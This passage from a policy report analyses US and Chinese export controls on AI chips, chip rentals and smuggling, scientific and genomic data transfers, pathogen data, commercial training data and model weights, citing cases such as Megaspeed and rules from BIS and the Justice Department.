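Suppose a Malaysian-owned company orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai software company. The exporter needs a licence because of the destination, since Malaysia is among the five countries that BIS added in November. It also needs one because of the planned use. The 1,000 rented H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, and the customer's Singapore address doesn't matter because its ultimate parent is in China.

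BIS will review the rental case by case, although it would presume denial if the Shanghai company owned the data centre. One practical argument for treating a tenant more leniently than an owner is that the Malaysian operator can cut off a tenant and keep the chips, though the tenant would still have any model it had already trained.

If the customer rents only 700 chips, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, and the destination is the only reason the exporter needs a licence. If the customer asks for another 300 a year later, the operator must get a licence before agreeing. Morrison Foerster note that this duty falls on whoever has the chips, even a company that played no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid these requirements, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

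An American cloud company needs no destination licence for chips going to its own data centre in Malaysia, but the exporter would still need a licence to supply 1,000 H200s for rental to a Chinese customer. The exemption gives American companies an advantage over Malaysian competitors. BIS can defend it by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish, though being American doesn't guarantee that a company knows its customers.

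The rule also covers some deals that began before it existed. If the Malaysian operator was already renting out the 1,000 chips on 19 November, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must stop or "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because the chips have already arrived and the operator is outside the United States, so BIS's most reliable sanction is to refuse it the next generation of chips. For some shipments that were already on their way, exporters have until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

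Older contracts may also cause legal problems. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese remote users "contestable". Operators who relied on BIS's opinions from 2009 onwards can no longer be sure that BIS considers their conduct lawful.

Suppliers had begun to adjust before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business. If the quota applies to capacity, the rule is much stricter, because a partner with 10,000 H200s could still rent up to 4,900 to Chinese customers under the quota, more than six times BIS's limit. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that, after BIS released the rule, Nvidia told customers that serving Chinese clients could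 expose them to lawsuits. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Delayed contracts may still get licences, so the total does not measure how much computing power Chinese companies have permanently lost.

### What Congress could add

The new rule, as Wiley observes, narrows the old opinion on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to apply when a Chinese company rents a chip that was shipped from California to a data centre in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, which could cover chips in Texas as well as Malaysia.

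The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill still needed Senate approval and had not become law when BIS issued its rule ten months later. The rule makes the bill less urgent, but the bill still matters because BIS can repeal its own rule as quickly as it wrote it, and a statute would settle any doubt about BIS's authority.

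Another bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 to address diversion. It would require makers of controlled chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has a reliable count. Smugglers do not file returns, and the available estimates measure different things over different periods.

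Criminal cases provide the strongest evidence of chip smuggling. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that, since President Trump returned to office, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Even $2 billion would buy more than 60,000 chips at $30,000 each, or fewer if the price included servers. The amount actually smuggled could be lower than alleged, because prosecutors still have to prove their cases and some of the goods may never have arrived, or higher, because some smuggling may have gone undetected.

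The *Financial Times* investigated the sellers by examining sales contracts and company filings and interviewing people in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. This method can establish that a market exists and give rough prices, but it misses sellers whose paperwork the reporters never saw.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tries to estimate the total number of AI chips smuggled into China. Based on public evidence such as press investigations, it estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range matters more than the median because smuggling would fill one mid-sized data centre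 at the low end but be a main source of China's computing power at the high end.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which estimates from its own data that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. That amounts to about a million chips if each one, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, or 750,000 at 2 kilowatts. The total also depends on which chips count as restricted, because Nvidia sold some, such as the H800, to China legally before BIS banned them. The difference between this figure and the 140,000 for 2024 therefore doesn't show that smuggling has grown sevenfold.

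The estimates support the modest claim that far more chips are diverted than would fit in a few suitcases. In some years, the illegal trade may well have been larger than the roughly 80,000 chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in its third quarter. The number of diverted chips doesn't by itself show how much the controls are weakened, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support.

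### The Megaspeed case

The best-known investigation is into Megaspeed, the Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, and officials have described the case in unusual detail. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the premises and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

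Press reports say the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry in 2025, which the joint statement does not mention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the prosecutors. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the *New York Times* connected the pause with an approach to investigators by Nvidia's general counsel, who cited the agreement of a senior Commerce official. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. These accounts are partly compatible, because agencies often suspend their own inquiries while prosecutors prepare a criminal case, but that would not explain why Nvidia's lawyer was in contact with the investigators.

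Megaspeed denies breaking any law. It says that its chief executive left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. EconoTimes found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, and the joint statement six days later announced none. The former chief executive has also been accused of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The Justice Department had made no such finding by mid-November.

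BIS then put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that officials filed the rule on 23 November and that it covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Exporters now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion but did not find that any had occurred, so the listing is a precaution. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. If that is right, BIS has blacklisted part of a company that it had licensed to buy H200s.

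Megaspeed's listing came seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. A precaution that needs no proof of wrongdoing is most useful early, but other suppliers got no warning about Megaspeed from the Entity List in that time. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to keep a suspect unaware of an investigation, but that can hardly explain the delay, because agents had already visited the company and questioned its chief executive. The listing also does not recover chips that Megaspeed already has.

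### Customer checks and site visits

Exporters and officials already use two methods to find out where chips are and who uses them. The first is for exporters to check their customers before a sale. Under the November rule, data centres, foreign factories and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to name remote customers, including those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Customer checks are the only common method that directly addresses renting, because a rented chip can be where it should be while the wrong person is using it. But the checks depend on the customer's answers, and an exporter that asks too many questions may lose the sale.

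BIS can also send an agent to a data centre to compare the chips' serial numbers with the sales records. The agent does not need to check every chip. Suppose an operator should have 10,000 chips and has moved 500 elsewhere. If the agent picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 100 chips are gone, the agent needs about 300 numbers for the same chance. Inspectors can therefore detect large diversions with fairly little work at any site that lets them in.

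The arithmetic works only if officials have a complete and accurate list of the chips that should be there. Sastry and colleagues have proposed an international registry of AI chips that would provide this list, but for now officials must piece it together from company records, as they did when they asked Nvidia about Megaspeed. Visits also need the host country's consent. Singapore cooperated in June 2025. In China, American officials must arrange inspections through the Commerce Ministry, so buyers have time to prepare.

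### Verifying location and building limits into chips

A chip could also help to establish its own location. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

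If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. A reply from southern China, more than 1,800 kilometres away, would take at least 18 milliseconds. Someone can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply shows very little because the network may just be busy, so officials would need to treat it as a reason to visit.

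The technology to verify a chip's location partly exists. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including where they are. Honest operators could use it to prove that their chips are in place, but smugglers would not install it. BIS did not make location verification a condition of H200 sales under the January 2026 rule, and the Chip Security Act, which would make it compulsory, is still a proposal. Even a perfect system would not detect a Chinese customer renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would never have left the country.

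Limits built into hardware would go further. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), another report for the Center for a New American Security, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses several, including a chip that needs a signed digital licence to keep working at full speed. Each licence would cover a certain amount of use, after which the owner would have to request another, and a chip that had disappeared from its data centre would not get one. BIS's 2023 idea of restricting chips to small groups is another hardware limit. Governments do not currently require either for AI chips, and both would need hardware that resists tampering by an owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time. Neither would affect the chips that Nvidia has already sold.

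Nvidia objects to compulsory controls of this sort. In August 2025 it argued that hackers who discovered a kill switch or backdoor meant to stop smugglers could use it to shut down hospitals or banks. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a location check, which only reports the chip's location and cannot stop the chip from working.

The commercial objection applies to both. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. If suspicion alone can cause that reaction, a legal requirement to report a chip's location to an American company would give Chinese buyers, and perhaps others, a reason to prefer Huawei. The objection matters little for chips that BIS forbids China to have. It matters more for Malaysian or Brazilian operators who obey the rules but would have to accept an American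 check on their own equipment, and whose governments may want to know who else can see the results.

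## Deciding whether scientific data may be sent abroad

BIS licenses exports of AI chips, but no single American agency licenses transfers of scientific data. A laboratory therefore has to check several bodies of law that different officials wrote for different purposes, though most turn out not to apply.

Suppose an American university laboratory has sequenced the genomes of 120 volunteers and wants to share them with a university in Shanghai. Its director needs to know whether BIS would treat the genomes as controlled technology, and whether the laboratory's plan to publish exempts them. The director must also check the Justice Department's rule on personal data and any conditions on the laboratory's funding.

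### Technology and fundamental research

The genomes are unlikely to count as "technology" under the EAR, because they are not instructions for anything. Design files for a controlled instrument would count, and the laboratory might need a licence to send those to China.

Even controlled technology is exempt if it comes from fundamental research. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the exemption to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, which left the results of such research unrestricted as far as possible. The government was supposed to classify any results that were too dangerous to share. BIS follows the same approach and defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or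 national security restrictions.

The exemption applies before publication as long as the researchers intend to publish. A physicist can therefore send results to a colleague in Beijing months before the article appears. By contrast, nuclear weapons data is secret under American law from the moment it exists.

A laboratory can lose the exemption through its contracts. If a chipmaker pays a university to measure how a new etching gas behaves, and keeps the right to veto publication, the university has accepted a proprietary restriction and may need a licence to show the results to a Chinese doctoral student. If the chipmaker only reads the manuscript before publication to remove its own trade secrets or file a patent, the exemption still applies.

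The Entity List doesn't close this gap, because it restricts only what is already subject to the regulations. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who they alleged also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the list. According to Mayer Brown, they counted about 58 papers by the professor that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them written with the centre. If the work was fundamental research, the Entity List did not forbid those papers. The chairmen relied on a separate law, which stops NASA from spending federal money on cooperation with China.

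Members of Congress who want to narrow the exemption argue that China's military-civil fusion policy passes the results of open collaboration to weapons laboratories. Defenders reply that American science gains more than it loses from openness, because openness attracts foreign researchers and lets others find mistakes. Both arguments can be right about different fields. The 1985 directive offers officials classification or openness and almost nothing in between. A bill introduced in September 2025 would instead deny federal funding for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports national defence.

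### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

The closest thing to an American export control on scientific data is a Justice Department rule meant mainly to protect people. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under emergency powers, and it took effect on 8 April 2025. It covers transfers to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives blackmail, espionage and the tracking of officials as its main reasons for restricting access. One of its examples is a *WIRED* investigation in which reporters got location data on phones in Germany from an American broker. They found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. Before the rule, a foreign intelligence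 service could have bought the same data legally.

The rule applies to "bulk" data, and the amount that counts as bulk depends on the type. The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* sets these thresholds:

| Data about Americans | Bulk means more than | Sale or licensing | Vendor, employment or investment deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | Prohibited | Prohibited |
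| Other "'omic" data (large-scale measurements of proteins, gene activity or chemical marks on DNA) | 1,000 people | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Health records | 10,000 people | Prohibited | Restricted |
| Financial records | 10,000 people | Prohibited | Restricted |
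| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people | Prohibited | Restricted |

A restricted deal may go ahead if the American party meets federal cybersecurity requirements. A hospital that meets them may hire a Chinese company to maintain computers holding health records on 20,000 patients. The hospital may not hire the company if the computers hold 20,000 genomes that the company could read. The Attorney General can license exceptions.

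No minimum amount applies to data that a seller markets as being about government staff, or to precise locations at listed government sites. If a collection contains several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Removing names or encrypting the files makes no difference, because the department thinks an adversary may still be able to identify people.

### Sharing 120 genomes

The laboratory's 120 genomes are bulk data, and the university in Shanghai is a "covered person", the rule's term for a restricted recipient. The rule still permits the transfer if the two laboratories are just writing a paper together, because it covers only commercial data deals and vendor, employment or investment agreements. In one of the rule's examples, an American shares bulk 'omic data with a co-author in a country of concern, with no payment in either direction, and does not break the rule.

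If the Shanghai university gives the laboratory a grant and requires it to share the genomes, the Justice Department treats the arrangement as data brokerage, which is prohibited. An unpaid exchange is allowed, although it would send the same genomes to the same recipient and a hostile intelligence service would learn just as much from it. Stopping a trade in Americans' data while leaving unpaid science alone is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves an obvious gap.

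The count towards the threshold of more than 100 people includes everything the laboratory has given the same partner in covered deals over the previous twelve months, so it could not avoid the rule by selling 60 genomes in March and 60 in September. Only Americans and people in the United States count, however. If 25 of the volunteers were Germans living in Germany, the total would be 95, and the laboratory could sell all 120 genomes. Guidance from WashU (2025), the university in St Louis, gives the threshold as 100 or more people, but under the rule a collection of exactly 100 falls just short.

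A Chinese citizen who lives in the United States is a US person under the rule and can normally work with all 120 genomes in the American laboratory. BIS would treat releasing controlled technology to the same person as an export. A university therefore cannot use one nationality check for both sets of rules.

The laboratory could also put the genomes in an open repository if the volunteers had agreed to this. The rule excludes data that is lawfully available to the public, so the Shanghai university could then download all the genomes, even though the laboratory may not sell them to the university. If the laboratory sells the genomes to a European company, the rule also requires the contract to forbid resale to China or the other listed countries.

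Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to stop data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026) points out that the law has no bulk threshold, so it can apply to a sale of five genomes. The law is unlikely to affect this laboratory, because it defines a broker as an entity that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned.

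### Conditions that come with public money

The Justice Department's rule does not apply to work done under a federal grant. If a grant pays a hospital to study human genomes, the rule lets the hospital hire a Chinese laboratory for that study, which it would otherwise prohibit. The exemption covers only what the grant funds. If the grant paid only for a sequencing machine, the hospital could not use the exemption to give the genomes to a Chinese contractor.

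Funders impose their own restrictions. Since April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access repositories, which hold genetic and health data that researchers must apply to see. If the 120 genomes came from one of these repositories, the laboratory could not give them to the partner in Shanghai, even for free. A scientist who collected the genomes with private money would have more freedom to share them, as long as the partner paid nothing.

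The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a broader restriction in July 2026. Mayer Brown reports that researchers will not be able to spend NSF money on collaborations with organisations on several government lists, including the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The restriction will apply even to work that is exempt from export control, and to data about batteries as well as data about people.

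The BIOSECURE Act, part of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and stops contractors and grant recipients from using them in federal work. Existing contracts have a five-year grace period. The law could stop the laboratory from using a listed Chinese company to sequence genomes under a federal grant, but would not stop it from emailing the genomes to Shanghai. It may still protect more data than an email ban would, because a sequencing company handles samples from many laboratories.

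### The same case with materials data

Now suppose the laboratory has measurements of how well 50,000 solid compounds conduct lithium ions, instead of genomes. A Chinese battery company wants to use the measurements to train a model that proposes new battery materials. Officials in Washington have begun to call this kind of scientific data a strategic asset.

The Justice Department's rule does not apply to the measurements because it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if the data is a trade secret. The laboratory could sell the whole collection for $10 million without breaking the rule. NIH's restrictions and the BIOSECURE Act are also irrelevant.

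The export regulations probably would not apply. If the laboratory intends to publish the measurements, they are exempt as fundamental research. If it keeps them secret to sell them, it loses that exemption, and BIS would ask whether they are technology for a controlled item. Measurements of ordinary battery materials would usually need no licence for China. The laboratory would have to be more careful if the buyer was on the Entity List or served the Chinese military, or if the measurements showed how to make a controlled material, such as certain alloys for jet engines.

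American law blocks the sale of 101 genomes, which would add almost nothing to a model trained on the half million in UK Biobank, but generally allows the sale of a materials collection that could save a competitor years of work. The rule makes sense for preventing blackmail and surveillance, since even 101 people can include a useful target, but it restricts the wrong data for protecting scientific leadership.

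A government could fill the gap by requiring a licence to export valuable materials data, but officials would first have to decide which data is valuable. This is harder than assessing a chip, whose processing performance is on its data sheet, because the value of 50,000 measurements depends on how accurate they are and what the buyer already has. Failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish, can be as useful for training a model as successful ones. A general limit on the number of measurements would probably stop a lot of harmless work and miss a small collection that someone could use to solve an important problem.

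### Controls on laboratory instruments

BIS has tried to control some biological data by restricting the machines that produce it. In January 2025 it added certain advanced flow cytometers and mass spectrometers to its control list, so exporters need a licence to send them to China. A flow cytometer passes cells one at a time through laser beams and measures many features of each. The controlled mass spectrometers identify and measure proteins.

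BIS explained that the machines can generate high-quality, detailed biological data, some of it suited to developing AI and biological design tools. It worried that other countries could use biotechnology for military purposes, including improving soldiers' performance and possibly making biological weapons. This reasoning treats the data as something like a controlled product, even though the licence requirement applies to the machines.

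The instrument is easier to control than its output because it is large, has a serial number and needs servicing, and its maker knows where it was installed. But the control has the same weakness that chip controls had before November 2026. A Chinese laboratory could use the instrument without owning it, by sending samples to a service laboratory in another country and receiving the results by email. The entry for the instrument does not control ordinary measurements made with it, although the Justice Department's rule may apply if the measurements come from Americans.

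The same instruments help doctors classify leukaemias and researchers develop vaccines, so licence delays can hurt medical work that no government wants to stop. Foreign manufacturers may also fill the orders. The control can still slow a laboratory that needs many machines at once to build a large dataset, which is closer to what BIS said it was worried about.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal for new controls with the best evidence covers a very narrow range of data about viruses and other pathogens. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop AI models from learning to help design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

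Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on properties that make viruses dangerous to animals and to people. Level 4 covers data on changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form. Researchers might only have to register to use level 1 data, but they would need prior screening to use level 4 data and could use it only in a secure computing system. They would bring their programs to that system, and staff would check the results before releasing them.

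The evidence comes from models trained with some data left out. The developers of ESM3, a protein design model, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting sequences from viruses it had not seen.

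These results support the idea that training data shapes what a biological model can do. They also show why one developer leaving data out is not enough, since someone else with the data and a copy of the model can restore the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore favor controlling the data itself, but only newly created data, because trying to recall sequences that thousands of laboratories already have would not work.

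The tests measured predictions on a computer, and making a dangerous virus in a laboratory takes much more than that. The levels also assume that data from experiments on what a virus does are more dangerous to train a model on than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will spread or survive. If models can learn the dangerous properties that way, the upper levels will protect the wrong data and officials will have to revise them.

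Restricted access could also slow the health research that most needs the data, because vaccine developers study the same properties of a pathogen as someone planning an attack. NIH committees already take months over some requests for genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteeing a deadline for each decision and an appeal to an independent body. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants.

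These safeguards make the plan more workable but more expensive, since the secure systems would need enough computing power to train AI models. The plan also requires other countries to join, because a laboratory elsewhere could repeat an experiment and publish the results, making the American restriction useless. Unlike an export control, the levels would apply to scientists inside the United States as well as abroad, which is appropriate because a pandemic could start anywhere.

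### Licences for digital genetic sequences

The United States controls exports of certain pathogens and their genetic material. Shipping DNA from a listed virus abroad may require a licence, but emailing the virus's published sequence generally does not. Companies can make DNA from a digital sequence, so controlling only physical DNA looks incomplete. BIS could also require export licences for the sequences of listed pathogens.

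A licence requirement for sequences would be much less targeted than Biosecurity Data Levels. Scientists keep sequences in public databases with copies in several countries, and BIS exempts almost all published information from export controls. The requirement would have to remove that exemption for a whole class of biological data, and American courts might see this as a restriction on speech. It would have little effect on sequences that are already public, and a foreign laboratory with a sample could sequence it anyway.

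Requiring licences to send scientific data abroad could seriously harm public health. Chinese scientists published the first genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and its partners at NIH settled the design of their vaccine. If the Chinese or American government had required a licence for each recipient, laboratories around the world would have lost time at the start of a pandemic. An emergency exception would help only if officials recognised the emergency immediately.

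Companies that make DNA are better placed to stop someone from turning a sequence into a virus, because they can check both the order and the customer. That check works whether the customer got the sequence from an American database or elsewhere. A licence for unpublished data on a few dangerous variants might still be worthwhile, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose something close to this.

### Commercial training data

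American companies also sell data made specifically to train AI models. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026), Ibrahim Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argues that the government should stop them from selling it to Chinese laboratories. He points out that the United States restricts the chips used to train these models but almost completely ignores the data.

Much of this data now consists of training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. For one set of tests, the data company Mercor hired 256 professionals, including former bankers and consultants, who each spent five to ten days creating imaginary firms with files and working software. Dagher cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a good copy of a workplace messaging program costs about $300,000. The six leading Chinese laboratories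 reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies. At Epoch's price, that would buy nearly 1,700 such environments, though the laboratories also pay for other services, such as expert-written answers.

Dagher argues that this data is hard to replace. Four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market, by one industry count, and customers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. An American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. These facts show that the data is valuable, but to judge whether a ban was worthwhile, an official would also need to know how many months it would delay a Chinese developer.

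The proposal would extend the Justice Department's existing rule. The president would declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency, and the department would ban sales to listed Chinese developers. For every other customer, the seller would have to find out who owns the company and what it intends to train. Presidents may not use these emergency powers to regulate "informational materials", so Dagher would restrict data made to a buyer's specification but not open datasets. If adopted, the plan would use emergency powers to restrict data that has been described as a strategic asset.

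Copying is the obvious problem. A Chinese laboratory could buy data through a company in Singapore, or a lawful customer could pass on the files, and no inspector could find the extra copy. Dagher replies that data companies can check each customer because they have only a few large ones, and that whistleblowers would have a financial reason to report violations. This is fairly convincing for a custom order worth millions, because the buyer usually returns with new requests and the seller learns what the buyer is working on. It is less convincing for a finished dataset that a buyer can resell.

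Instead of buying American data, Chinese laboratories could also hire foreign experts directly, buy from companies in other countries, or train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Dagher accepts that China could replace some of the data but says it would have to use its own scarce chips and labour. A ban would also give Chinese data companies customers who now buy from American ones, much as chip controls have helped Huawei. It might therefore hurt Chinese developers more in its first few years than later.

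Dagher would exempt open datasets, so academic science would lose little directly. But a company could not sell a custom set of expert medical cases to a listed Chinese developer, even one building a tool to help doctors diagnose cancer. The government could exempt medical data, but it would then have to decide whether an environment that trains a model to reason about patients also makes it better at other work.

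### China's data rules

China restricts more kinds of data than the United States does, partly because it bases its restrictions on the data's importance to the state. Its Data Security Law of 2021 creates the categories of "important" and "core" data. Important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and is more strictly controlled.

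A company that wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a security assessment by the internet regulator. The definitions of important data are so broad that a company might fear they cover almost anything, from maps to factory records. In 2024 the regulator eased this problem by saying that companies need not seek an assessment for important data unless officials have notified them or publicly designated the data as important. It also exempted data from academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data. A Chinese laboratory with 50,000 measurements of battery materials might therefore be able to send them abroad freely, depending on whether officials have designated that kind of data as important.

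China has had separate rules for human genetic data since 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China, and Chinese institutions need approval to send samples abroad. To share genetic information with a foreign partner, they must report the transfer to the health authorities and hand over a backup copy. Transfers of genomes from more than 500 people need a security review.

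If the Shanghai university wanted to send 120 Chinese genomes to the American laboratory, it would have to report the transfer but would not normally need the security review. The Chinese threshold is higher than the American one, but China's rules apply to unpaid scientific exchange as well as sales. China has enforced its genetic data rules against its own institutions. In 2015 officials penalised the genomics company BGI and a Shanghai hospital for research with Oxford University in which BGI sent genetic information abroad without permission.

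China is considering controls on models trained with sensitive data. In July 2026, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Commerce Ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about export limits. On 16 October, the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the government's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine. The notice, which 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces, invited comments until 15 November. Until the government adopts a final version, exporters must register before transferring any of these technologies.

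The draft would ban the export of large models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data. 凤凰网's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a state media account, says this would apply to models of any size. The draft would not cover technology developers have already released openly or described in academic papers. The commentary adds that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences since the announcement, so the interim procedure had not stopped such exports.

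According to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry also says that installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting it, but letting foreign customers use it over a network would not. The ministry gave this assurance for restricted models, and it is less clear whether it extends to models trained on core data, whose answers might reveal some of what they had learned.

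American law handles that risk differently. The Justice Department's rule gives the example of a chatbot trained on Americans' health records that will repeat some of them if asked the right questions. A company that knows this is forbidden to license the chatbot to its Chinese parent. If the chatbot cannot reveal the records, the rule does not block the license merely because they were used in training. Under the Chinese draft, training on core data would be enough for a ban. The Chinese approach is stricter but harder to enforce, because officials usually cannot tell from a finished model what data went into it and would have to rely on the developer's records.

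## Controlling trained models and their outputs

Training an AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, but the trained model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours. As with a dataset, a government has to prevent the first copy because it cannot recall later ones.

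Many foreign customers don't need a copy of a model's weights to use it. They send questions over a network to the developer's servers and receive answers. A customer who collects enough answers can use them to train another model. A government might therefore try to control the weights, access to the running model, or what customers do with its answers. BIS tried to control weights in January 2025 with a general rule, and access in June 2026 with a letter to one company.

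### The January 2025 control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip exports, put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the control covered closed weights, meaning those a developer keeps private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of eighteen close allies. As an exception, companies from those countries could receive the weights there without a licence if they met certain conditions, including storing them in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

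The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also covered weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign developer trained a model above the threshold on controlled American chips, BIS treated the chips as a major component of the plant that produced the model, so the weights fell under American rules. The rule also warned cloud companies to be suspicious when they helped certain foreign-owned customers train such a model, because the customer might move the weights to its home country afterwards.

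This threshold is harder to check than a chip's because a laboratory can test an H200's speed, while outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations were used to train a model. BIS let developers classify their own models or ask it for guidance.

BIS exempted published weights from export controls, as it does other published technology. It also exempted closed weights less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better model anyway. This was sensible, but it meant that a Chinese developer could end the controls on a closed American model by publishing the weights of a more powerful one.

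The control never took practical effect, because the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the whole Diffusion Rule in May 2025. A year later, GAO, the audit office of Congress, answered a question from Senator Warren about the press release announcing this. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), it found that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026, and the important part it kept concerned chips.

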